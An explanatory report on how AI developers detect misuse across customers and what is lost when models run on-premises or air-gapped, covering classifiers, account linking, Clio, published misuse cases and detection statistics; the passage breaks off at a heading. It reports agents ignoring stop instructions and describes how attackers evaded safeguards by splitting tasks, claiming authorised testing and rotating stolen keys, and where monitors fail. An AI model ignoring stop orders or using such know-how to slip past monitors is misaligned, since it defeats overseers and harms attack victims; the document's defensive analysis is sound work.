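# Detecting AI misuse across customers when models run in isolated local deployments

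## Who can see how an AI model is used

Most companies that train large AI models run them on their own machines or a cloud company's and sell access over the internet. In this arrangement, called a hosted deployment, requests from many customers (the organisations that buy or run the model) arrive in one place. The developer (the company that trained the model) can check these requests for misuse, such as fraud or help with breaking into computer networks. It can also compare different customers' activity, which is called cross-customer detection. No customer can do this alone, because none has the others' records.

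In an isolated deployment, the model runs on machines that the customer controls, and the developer receives little or no data about its use. If those machines have no outside network connection, the deployment is air-gapped. Until recently, customers had few ways to run the strongest American models in isolation. Google began to offer its Gemini models on customers' own hardware in 2025, as CIO Dive reported, and Anthropic's Claude models followed on 2 December 2026 through the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes this as the first time that Claude has run inside customers' own data centres. The offer also includes OpenAI's models, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

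### What one request leaves behind

Suppose an insurer has built an assistant for its claims staff on a model hosted by its developer. A claims handler, the end user, types a question. The insurer's server adds instructions and sends the text to the developer with a key that identifies the insurer's account. The developer's machines run the model and return an answer.

By default, OpenAI records prompts and responses in abuse monitoring logs and keeps them for up to 30 days. The logs can also hold the output of classifiers, automated systems that score a request, a response or a whole conversation for signs of misuse. Besides classifiers, OpenAI uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of files already known to be harmful.

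Since GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted requests by risk score. A customer whose requests repeatedly score high gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends that customer's access to the model.

A developer can also see data other than the text itself. OpenAI classes account details, billing information and usage statistics as "system data", separate from what customers write. A developer that deals directly with consumers can collect much more. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company records names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment information, the type of device, the times of access, and the network address and the location it implies. That policy does not cover data that Anthropic processes on behalf of business customers. In the insurer's case, the developer also gets less technical data, because the insurer's server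 contacts it rather than the claims handler's laptop, so the network address in its records is the insurer's.

Many business customers ask for zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement that the provider does not store prompts or responses after it has answered a request. The developer's classifiers still check requests as they pass through, and a positive result can override the agreement. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged content for up to two years even under ZDR. But if a request wasn't flagged and a later discovery makes it look suspicious, the developer cannot go back and read it because the text was not stored.

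A developer that hosts its own model already has the requests, so it doesn't need telemetry, the data about use that a system sends back to its supplier. When the model runs somewhere else, telemetry is the developer's only routine source of information, and the customer or the cloud company may decide how much of it to send.

### Degrees of isolation

The table lists arrangements roughly in order of how visible the model's use is, starting with the most visible. "Developer" always means the company that trained the model, even when another company operates the machines.

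| Arrangement | What the developer sees | Who can investigate | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with stored logs | Prompts, responses, classifier scores, account and billing data, timing, network address of the sender | The developer | The developer, for one end user or a whole customer |
| Hosted, with ZDR | Content only while answering; afterwards account and usage data, plus flagged content under some agreements | The customer, from its own records; the developer, from what remains | The developer |
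| Hosted by a partner cloud company | No prompts or responses | The cloud company, where it keeps logs; the customer | The cloud company |
| Hosted, with logs held by the customer | Limited safety signals, such as the category and severity of an alert | The customer; the developer if the customer shares content | The developer |
| Connected on-premises | No prompts or responses | The customer | The customer; probably also the company that operates the machines |
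| Air-gapped | Nothing while the model runs | The customer | The customer |
| Downloadable weights, no contract | Nothing, often including who the user is | Whoever runs the machine | Whoever runs the machine |

A model on a partner cloud can be isolated from its developer, even though the deployment doesn't look isolated. On Bedrock, a service through which AWS sells several developers' models, the developer delivers a copy of its model and AWS runs it in accounts that AWS alone owns and operates and the developer cannot access. For some of the strongest models, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what classifiers flag. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that the company can question a customer by email and suspend its access, but does not pass stored content to the developer. A version from spring 2026 also allowed AWS to share anonymised classifier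 metrics with developers, but the later version omits that statement.

Anthropic sells Claude through AWS in two ways, and the product determines who handles the customer's data. On Bedrock, AWS handles it, so AWS can still see usage across customers, but only its own. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the data under the same rules as on its own service.

With customer-held logs, the model stays on hosted machines and only the records move to storage that the customer controls. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced this option in 2026, amid disputes over how long they could keep business customers' data.

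The new on-premises offer moves the model as well. AWS installs and runs the hardware, which it calls an AI Factory, in a data centre where the customer supplies the space and power. Prompts and responses stay inside, and Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, described the workloads as inaccessible to both AWS and Anthropic. However, Business Quarter noted that each AI Factory keeps a management link to a parent AWS region. A customer can therefore be connected to AWS without letting either company see how people use the model. The link probably lets AWS, as operator, stop the service.

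An air gap removes that possibility too. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* points out that disconnected sites cannot rely on live cloud detection, policy updates, or revocation (remotely withdrawing permission to run something). Any checks the site needs must be in place before it disconnects.

An air-gapped site and a hobbyist with a downloaded model are much alike technically, because in both cases the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, sit on a machine the developer cannot reach. They differ legally, because a customer under contract has a known name and address, and its supplier can require it to keep logs, allow inspections or report incidents as a condition of the next update. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, observed that nobody can monitor local AI from outside without hacking into it, and that users who hold the weights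 can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The two cases can also overlap. In June 2026 the software company Palantir began offering US agencies NVIDIA's openly downloadable models on air-gapped systems. The agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*.

### Why customers want isolation

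For most organisations that ask for isolation, it is closer to a requirement for using AI at all than to a loophole.

Hospitals and law firms perhaps have the clearest case for running models locally. Sokhansanj's review describes researchers who used local models to anonymise radiology reports, and others who built an offline chatbot to help people manage high blood pressure. A log of a lawyer's prompts on someone else's server could leak, and it could cause a client to lose the legal privilege that protects confidential communications in court. Companies have similar worries about source code and unreleased research. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that, for many organisations, retention requirements conflict with their security obligations or with commitments to the people they serve.

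Some customers have to run models locally. Amazon's examples are public bodies and regulated industries that must keep certain data on their premises, and organisations in countries with strict data sovereignty laws, which govern where data may go and whose courts can reach it. Akbank, a Turkish bank that wants Claude for customer support and risk management, is subject to local rules of this kind. Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *Claude on-premises* that, before the on-premises offer, the need to send prompts to an outside cloud often ended the discussion for banks and public authorities. Some customers who use a partner cloud also want to keep their data from the model's developer. When AWS changed its terms in 2026 to allow sharing with developers, the security firm Securosis protested that regulated and European companies had chosen Bedrock because developers never saw their data. AWS now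 states in *Data retention* that it does not share content with developers.

Sovereignty concerns dependence on suppliers as well as control of data. A customer that relies on a foreign supplier can lose the service through a price rise, a change of terms or a political dispute. Sokhansanj adds the risks of surveillance and censorship, since a central platform can log every prompt and a government can demand the log. An activist in an authoritarian country has the same technical need as a bank, and a stronger moral case for having it met. On-premises Claude only partly reduces dependence on suppliers. Cornelißen stresses that customers still need AWS and Anthropic.

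Speed matters where a model works beside a sensor or a machine, in a factory or a vehicle, and sending requests to a distant data centre would take too long. Ships, aircraft and remote sites may have no dependable connection. Cost is the most disputed reason for running a model locally. A local model saves the fee on each request, but somebody has to buy the hardware. Gates (2026) argued in *Running on-premise in an agentic world* that on-premises AI is costly, slow and soon out of date. AWS estimates that an AI Factory takes three to six months to install once the building is ready.

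Customers' reasons for running models locally call for different degrees of isolation. A factory that does so for faster answers can send the developer a weekly count of classifier alerts without losing that benefit. Data residency rules might also permit such a count, provided it contains no personal data. A defence agency may treat even its number of requests per day as secret, because a sudden rise could reveal an operation. How much misuse detection anyone can restore therefore depends partly on the customer's reason for isolation, which the term "on-premises" does not specify.

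### Three levels of comparison

"Detecting patterns across interactions" can mean at least three things, and they need very different data.

A developer can compare the requests within one session to look for a harmful task split into steps that each look innocent, or an AI agent that kept working after its user told it to stop. Software that follows the session from start to finish has the information needed to detect both, and it can run on any machine, including an air-gapped one.

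Misuse detection can also involve comparing different accounts at one customer, or separate conversations by the same person there. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* describes somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. To connect the two, a system must keep records for longer than a session and know that the same person wrote both. Linking means establishing that separate accounts or events belong to one actor. The customer is usually better placed to do this than the developer, because it knows its own staff and users.

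A developer that hosts its own model relies on customers to help it tell end users apart. OpenAI asks customers to attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable code for the end user, which customers can make by scrambling an email address or internal user number so that OpenAI does not learn it. The code lets OpenAI block one person without blocking their colleagues, but OpenAI only recommends it and does not require it. The effect of omitting it is clearest at resellers such as OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests on to many developers. If a customer's requests carry no identifier, all of that customer's end users appear to the developer as one user, and one person's violation can affect the whole account.

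Finally, a developer can compare activity across customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports cases of misuse through stolen enterprise credentials, and notes that they are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. An attacker might steal login credentials from an insurer, a university and a shipping firm, and send a third of the work through each. Each victim's records would then contain a few odd requests among thousands of ordinary ones. A careful security team at the insurer might catch the requests made with its own credentials, but it could not learn that the same attacker was also using the university's. The safety identifier would not necessarily help a developer make the connection either, because each customer makes its own codes and the attacker would normally appear under three unrelated ones.

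Sources often don't distinguish between these levels. For example, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) discusses in one passage people who repeatedly probe safeguards, people who coordinate across accounts, and agents that ignore an instruction to stop. The agent's behaviour is visible within one session, and repeated probing may be visible within one customer's logs. Coordination across accounts could happen within one company or across several. Only the second case requires comparing customers, because a system that reads one customer's logs has no access to the others', however long it keeps the logs and however well it analyses them.

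## How developers find misuse spread across accounts

Developers find misuse of hosted models mainly with software that scores traffic as it passes through. Staff look closely only at the small part that the software flags. Anthropic has described in some detail the steps between a suspicious request and a ban. Its threat reports and OpenAI's give examples of these steps in practice.

### From a flagged request to a rule for every customer

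Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are Claude models, each of which detects one kind of violation. Several run at once during a conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. The classifiers must process trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) using little compute and without disrupting harmless work.

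A classifier that checks each request separately can miss a harmful task split into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian actor who used free Claude accounts to build phishing pages and spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did less well when the actor broke the work into ordinary web-development jobs over later, smaller sessions.

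Developers keep some records of past activity so that they can spot patterns over time. A weak flag on one request means little, but the same flag every day for two weeks may justify a closer look. Stored records also let staff search old traffic for things they were not looking for at the time. For example, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served harmful ends.

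Nobody can read thousands of stored sessions, so a model condenses them. In Anthropic's method, called hierarchical summarisation, a model briefly summarises each interaction, then reviews the summaries together and reports concerns about the account as a whole. Anthropic uses it to monitor Claude's direct operation of computers and to look for possible cyber attacks. The method can reveal an automated propaganda operation even when each post looks normal on its own.

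An account summary covers only one account, so to find an actor who uses many, a developer looks for traits that separate accounts share. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions payment methods, network addresses, synchronised timing and request metadata (the technical details sent with a request). Text can also connect accounts. In one Iranian opposition network described in the September report, the accounts shared no infrastructure, but investigators found the same operating instructions in every workspace.

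Some links between accounts depend on evidence from outside the developer's records. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with hacking groups that security firms had already reported. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In another case, OpenAI (2025) tied accounts to Russian-speaking criminals partly through their posts in a Telegram channel.

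Most shared traits prove little on their own. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence that affects one unrelated pair in a million produces about 500,000 false matches. If a second trait is just as rare and independent of the first, the expected number of unrelated pairs that share both falls to about 0.5. But real traits are seldom independent. People who use the same VPN, a service that hides a user's network address, may well live in the same country and keep the same hours. Anthropic found that two Chinese surveillance operations had used the same exit address of a commercial VPN. Many strangers can share such an address, so a match warrants further investigation but is weak grounds for a ban.

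Human investigators then have to decide whether the accounts belong to one actor and who that actor is. Sometimes users reveal this themselves. The staff of several Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude their employers and roles. In the distillation cases, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at the Chinese AI company Moonshot. Investigators also have to judge whether the work is harmful, which can be hard from the text alone. A Russian procurement manager's requests for price quotes and supplier lists looked routine individually and became suspicious only alongside briefings on how to get around European trade controls.

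Once the investigators are satisfied, the developer bans the accounts, but the actor often comes back. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. So Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. It can also require users to prove their identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country.

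Banning a user does not stop software that already runs elsewhere. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards and runs on local models on the customer's premises. Anthropic could stop the consultant's programming work, but the platform stayed in operation.

Finally, the developer turns what it has learned into a detection rule. After Anthropic banned a Bangladeshi operator who had rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, it expected the operator to return and built detections for the operation's habits. On a hosted service, such a rule can protect every customer as soon as the developer turns it on, including those the operator has had no contact with, but an isolated copy of the model doesn't get the rule until someone delivers it.

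### Clio and its successors

Comparing conversations across accounts raises a privacy problem, because the developer would seem to need staff to read them. Anthropic tried to avoid this with Clio, a tool it made public in December 2024 (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

A Claude model reads each conversation and records its topic and a few other attributes, leaving out private details. Clio then converts these descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close. Claude writes a title and summary for each group and sorts the groups into broader categories. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, another model checks the remaining summaries for anything that could identify a person, and analysts see only the resulting groups.

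Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. They also ran it on a million real conversations from Claude's consumer service. In one safety investigation, Clio exposed a network of automated accounts producing text to push websites up in search results. No single conversation broke Anthropic's usage policy, but the accounts all used similar prompts, a pattern that could be found only with data from many accounts. Anthropic removed the accounts.

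Clio's privacy rules also limit what it can find. It requires a minimum group size to protect individuals, but a careful intruder's conversations from three stolen accounts would probably fall below that minimum or be grouped with many ordinary programming questions. Anthropic also excluded some accounts from the analysis, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements.

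By August 2025, Anthropic was using an insights tool of this kind alongside hierarchical summarisation. Topic groups can reveal an unfamiliar pattern without naming anyone, and account summaries identify who needs investigating. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had also built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and "behavioral fingerprinting", which recognises an actor by how its requests look. It has not explained either in as much detail as Clio. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a newer system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, looks for patterns across requests in logs that the customer stores. A later section covers this system.

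### Resold and stolen accounts

Linking accounts is harder because a large grey market means that many don't belong to just one person. Okta, a company that sells login and sign-up software, found resellers offering access to leading models at 70 to 90% below the official subscription price. One reseller, called Poison Claude, collected accounts that came with free credit and passed each buyer's request through whichever account it chose. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users.

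As a result, a developer may see one buyer's requests spread over many accounts, or many buyers' requests in one account. Anthropic found a single proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, which mixed the traffic of AI companies copying Claude with that of unrelated customers. In another case, an application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, came from an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Investigators traced the account's logins to proxies (intermediary servers) that an already banned group of accounts had also used. They needed records of the earlier group to recognize the connection.

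Fraud on this scale can leave signs before anyone sends a prompt. Okta, which has a commercial interest in the problem, counted over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up at one AI video company between June 2023 and July 2026. The attempts came from only 251 network addresses.

Stolen accounts are harder to detect because the owner is real and has a normal history. Attackers mostly steal API keys, the codes that a customer's software uses to identify itself. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and related organisations using only stolen keys, switching between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the hacktivist got into at least 14 of them. In another case, a member of a criminal group stole a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

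These thefts resemble the earlier example of the insurer, the university and the shipping firm. A developer could, in principle, notice that the same work had moved from one customer's key to another's. Anthropic does not say whether it caught the hacktivist that way.

Even a developer that hosts its own model may see only part of a network. Poison Claude relied on free AWS credit that can be used on Bedrock, where AWS does not pass stored content to the model's developer. Anthropic found that large proxy networks spread their traffic across its own service and cloud companies' services. Anthropic and the cloud companies would have to combine what they know to see a whole network.

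### What revealed the published cases

How a developer first noticed an operation helps show whether it could have been detected in an isolated deployment. If one account's behaviour revealed the operation, a monitor at a single site might also have caught it. An outside tip doesn't depend on the developer's records, but acting on it usually requires them. Only operations found by comparing accounts would clearly have gone unnoticed without data from several accounts.

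Anthropic's February 2026 report on distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the best argument for comparing activity across accounts. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, a request any business might make. It became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Other companies confirmed some of the findings from their own platforms.

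The activity has since grown. In the September report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly three million exchanges a day.

The distillation cases are good evidence that comparing accounts catches account fraud, but they are weaker evidence about what a developer loses when a bank or a ministry runs the model itself. The companies needed thousands of accounts because Anthropic does not sell to them and keeps banning them. An on-premises buyer has a contract and a known location, and no one would set up 24,000 such sites under false names. A customer that wanted to copy the model's abilities could also collect outputs on its own machines, where it would have no reason to spread the work out.

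In a similar case, a Chinese studio that ran a network of dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 real ones during two weeks in April 2026. The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play product, and Anthropic wrote that the deception was not visible from inside any exchange. Seeing it required a view of the whole business, which the studio had spread over more than 20 apps and a collection of throwaway organisations. The studio had that view from the start, so in an isolated deployment the party with the best evidence of fraud may be the one committing it.

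The espionage campaign of autumn 2025 gives less support to comparing accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms doing authorised tests. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the practical work, at times performing several operations per second.

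According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Sustained activity at that speed could stand out within a single account, and Anthropic does not say it found the attack by comparing customers. Seeing many accounts probably helped more during the ten-day investigation that followed, when the company banned further accounts as it found them.

The September report also covers an operation against about 50 organisations, but Anthropic does not say how it first detected it. The operators were Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, and at least two were undergraduates. They ran teams of AI agents in parallel to scout foreign government networks, look for unknown flaws in security products and break into systems. The agents saved target lists and stolen credentials so that later sessions could continue the work. The victims included an education-technology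 company that lost student data and a Southeast Asian government agency that lost citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses.

The 50 organisations were victims of the attack and need not have been Anthropic's customers. One account can attack that many, so the number is not evidence for comparing customers. Pogorelec cites the case to explain why checks on single requests are not enough, and it supports that claim. A monitor with access to earlier sessions could have followed the campaign from day to day, and this kind of monitor can work with one customer's records alone.

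OpenAI's recent cases concern propaganda. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that was flattering to Russia. OpenAI started with AI-generated social media posts and expanded its investigation from there. An investigator can trace posts to the account that wrote them without comparing customers, but finding the rest of the cluster presumably required some linking between accounts.

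In October OpenAI banned two more groups, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. One was an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The other was Russian, and its members used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. An investigator could learn a great deal from a single account containing such reports.

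The table lists the first sign of trouble in further cases from the September report by Anthropic.

| Operation | Claude accounts | First sign that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic | One | A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | One | A tip from OpenAI about a banned actor that had returned to its service |
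| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | One | Investigations in the region; the sites had published near-identical articles within three minutes |
| Election manipulation aimed at Malaysia | One | "Internal detections" |
| Articles and broadcasts for Russian state media | Four | "Internal detections" |
| Fake Bengali news | 29, with one operator | "Internal investigations" |
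| A platform giving virologists access to blocked models | Several | One request that a classifier blocked |

Large operations often used few AI accounts. The French agency's 70 sites looked like independent newsrooms and had over 250 fake commenters on X, but the articles came from a single Claude account. The signs of coordination were visible on the open web.

The investigation of the virology platform began with even less evidence, a single request that a classifier blocked in May 2026. The request was for help with a grant application that proposed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a service for dozens of researchers in countries where it does not sell Claude. The service sent its users' requests through a ZDR arrangement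 that hid their content, but its programmers used resold accounts outside that arrangement and wrote openly about their customers. This probably gave investigators much of their evidence. The operator returned within days of the bans.

So the first clue can be small and local even when the operation is large. A developer's wider records often help it work out how far an operation extends rather than discover it in the first place, but published reports usually don't distinguish the two. Of the nine influence operations in the September report, two came to light through tips. Anthropic credits the other seven to its own detections or investigations, which could mean comparing thousands of accounts or following up an alert about one.

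### What the case counts leave out

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found and do not represent typical misuse. OpenAI (2025) reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted and publicly described over 40 networks since February 2024. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of networks OpenAI missed, which can't be determined from the ones it caught.

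Some cases in the reports suggest that the share of misuse that goes undetected is not small. Attackers used stolen keys for weeks. In one of the Chinese surveillance cases, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic learned of two operations only because outsiders pointed them out. But nobody can estimate a rate from a few failures, and Anthropic's reports do not give the number of harmless accounts that its systems flagged or banned.

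Some misuse is also invisible to any one developer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and for the replies it suggested to its human staff. Developers exchange some findings, such as the Kenyan tip, and a later section covers how well this works.

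Developers could measure their detection rates better than they have so far. A company could ask testers to imitate known operations from accounts its monitoring staff don't know about, and count how many the staff catch. It could also record, for every outside tip, whether it had already found the operation. The share it had already found would be a rough estimate of its detection rate, though a biased one, since outsiders tend to notice operations that are already public. To measure the value of cross-customer data, the company would have to run the same detectors twice on the same past misuse, once with all customers' records together and once with each customer's alone. Anthropic's threat reports contain no such test.

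## What separate sites cannot detect

There is no measured figure for how much detection is lost when nobody can compare customers, but a small calculation gives a rough idea of the loss and what it depends on.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 25 customers use the same model and each has 4,000 legitimate accounts, or 100,000 in total. Every week a classifier gives each account a suspicion score. Scores for legitimate accounts follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. A group of attackers controls 25 more accounts, one at each customer. Their requests look slightly odd, so these accounts average 1, with the same standard deviation.

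Each customer's security team investigates any account that scores above 3. A legitimate account has a 0.135% chance of scoring that high and an attacker's account has a 2.3% chance, so a team working alone will nearly always miss the attacker. There is about a 44% chance that at least one of the 25 teams gets an alarm about an attacker's account, but that team would have no reason to treat it differently from its other alarms. Across all the customers, legitimate accounts set off about 135 alarms and attackers' accounts set off 0.6 on average, so only about 0.4% of alarms are for attackers' accounts.

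Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. In the example, if the teams lowered the alarm level to 1, they would catch half of the attackers' accounts, but each team would also have to investigate more than 600 legitimate accounts every week.

Somebody who knows that the 25 accounts belong together can add up their scores. The total averages 25. When scores are independent, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so here it is 5. The attackers' total is therefore, on average, 5 standard deviations above the average total for 25 legitimate accounts. An alarm set at 3 standard deviations, a total of 15, catches the attackers 97.7% of the time. In general, if each of *n* linked accounts scores an average of μ standard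 deviations above normal, their total averages μ√*n* standard deviations above normal.

Scores can also be summed over time at a single customer. If one account's weekly scores are independent and average 1 for 25 weeks, a customer that keeps its own records can add up the scores and reach the same 97.7%. Separating the customers weakens detection most when the attackers do very little at each one.

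The calculation assumes that scores are independent, which is doubtful for accounts that have something in common. Colleagues may use the same templates or work on the same unusual project. If the correlation between scores within each group is just 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises from 5 to about 9.2. The alarm threshold of 15 then flags about 5% of legitimate groups. Raising the threshold until false alarms are as rare as before cuts the chance of catching the attackers to 39%.

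Linking accounts also depends on the classifier noticing something. If the attackers' accounts averaged 0.2 instead of 1, the linked total would set off the alarm only 2.3% of the time, and at an average of 0 linking would add nothing. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that every monitor in its tests was weakest on the harmful requests that the model would answer, which are the only ones where a monitor makes a difference. Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier, missed 19 out of 20 of them.

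The biggest assumption is that somebody has already linked the accounts.

### Searching for the right group

Without links, a developer that holds all 100,025 scores still has to work out which 25 belong together. *On combinatorial testing problems* (2009) analyses two simple approaches to this kind of problem. One is to add up all the scores. In the example, the attackers would raise the total by 25, which is too little to notice because the total's standard deviation is about 316.

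The other approach is to score every possible group and take the highest score, which statisticians call a scan statistic. There are about 10^100 ways to choose 25 accounts from 100,025, and some of those groups score very high by chance. The 25 highest-scoring legitimate accounts would total about 94, nearly 19 standard deviations above normal, compared with 5 for the attackers, so the search would flag the wrong accounts.

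The more groups a developer checks, the higher it must set the alarm threshold to avoid false accusations. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) gives a formula in which the safety margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. This growth is slow, but the number of groups can be enormous. The table applies the idea to the worked example, with the chance that any innocent group sets off the alarm held at about 0.135%.

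| Groups to check | Alarm level, in standard deviations | Chance of catching the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, because the links are known | 3.0 | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.9 | 17% |
| Every possible group of 25 | About 19 | Practically zero |

Shared payment methods, network addresses or distinctive instructions can cut the number of plausible groups from astronomical to a few thousand. So most of the benefit of a central view comes from these links, and collecting every site's suspicion scores without them would recover very little of that benefit.

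Such a scheme might not even show that a campaign exists. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes the statistical problem of detecting a sparse mixture, in which a small share of scores comes from a different distribution. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin found a boundary below which no test can tell a few weak signals from none in very large populations. As a rough guide, their result implies that the attackers' accounts in the example would need an average score of about 2.25 for the campaign to be detectable.

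A developer might do better by comparing the text of requests, which contains more information than a single score. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested this by adding groups of 50 accounts that were collecting answers to train a rival model to a set of real chatbot conversations. The monitor had no payment or network data and looked for accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction. Different versions of it caught straightforward campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%, while monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none.

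Those campaigns made up between 14 and 50% of the accounts compared. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that worked while keeping false alarms acceptably rare. In the worked example, the share is 0.025%. In one set of larger tests, the monitor could no longer find the campaign's accounts, although they would still have set off the alarm if it had examined them as a group.

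Khilar attributes much of the difficulty to ordinary users also acting together. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company may send similar requests from several accounts. To be detected, a campaign has to stand out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week. When Khilar simulated a customer testing the model from a few accounts, one version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks.

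Partial links helped a great deal. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96 to 100% of the full set, though this test also gave it the campaign's size and used unusually favourable alarm levels. These experiments covered only the copying of models, so the figures may not carry over to fraud or hacking. Like the arithmetic, they suggest that a few reliable links help more than a large amount of unlinked data.

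### What else the developer loses

A detector's alarm level depends on how legitimate accounts normally score, which the worked example assumed everyone knew. A customer with 200 accounts would see a legitimate account score above 3 only about once a month, so it would need years of records to set the level well. A developer with millions of accounts can set it quickly and keep it up to date.

Updating alarm levels matters because normal use changes. When Khilar set the levels only once, using early weeks, alarms went off in 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign, instead of the intended 1%. An air-gapped site that received its alarm levels with the model could have the same problem within months.

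But customers also know things about normal use that the developer doesn't. A bank's fraud team asks about scams because that is its job, and the bank knows which employees are on that team. For a large customer with stable work, this local knowledge may be more useful than an average across all customers.

Isolation also delays using one customer's discovery to protect the others. Suppose a campaign attacks a different one of the 25 customers each day, and each security team has a 10% chance of recognising it. If the developer can turn the first detection into a rule for every customer the same day, the campaign reaches about nine customers on average. If the sites are isolated and receive updates once a month, it may reach all 25. The same loss could occur if the attacks came from 25 unrelated criminals using the same trick, with no common attacker to link them.

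Developers also have less power to act against misuse in local deployments. A developer can close accounts on its own service, but if the model runs on a customer's machines, it has to persuade the customer to act or wait until the customer needs something from it, such as an update. That may work with a bank that has a rogue employee, but it will not work quickly when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse.

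The last loss affects future models and classifiers, because developers learn from misuse that got past their safeguards and cannot collect examples from sites that send nothing back. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* recommends adapting a classifier to a deployment by taking harmful and harmless requests from its real traffic, rewriting them in more and less direct language, and training on all of them. For an isolated site, the developer would have to guess what the traffic looks like. Customers on the hosted service lose something too, because the developer's examples will increasingly come from the customers who stay. If banks and defence agencies leave, the developer will see less of the misuse typical of those organisations.

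### Who can exploit isolation

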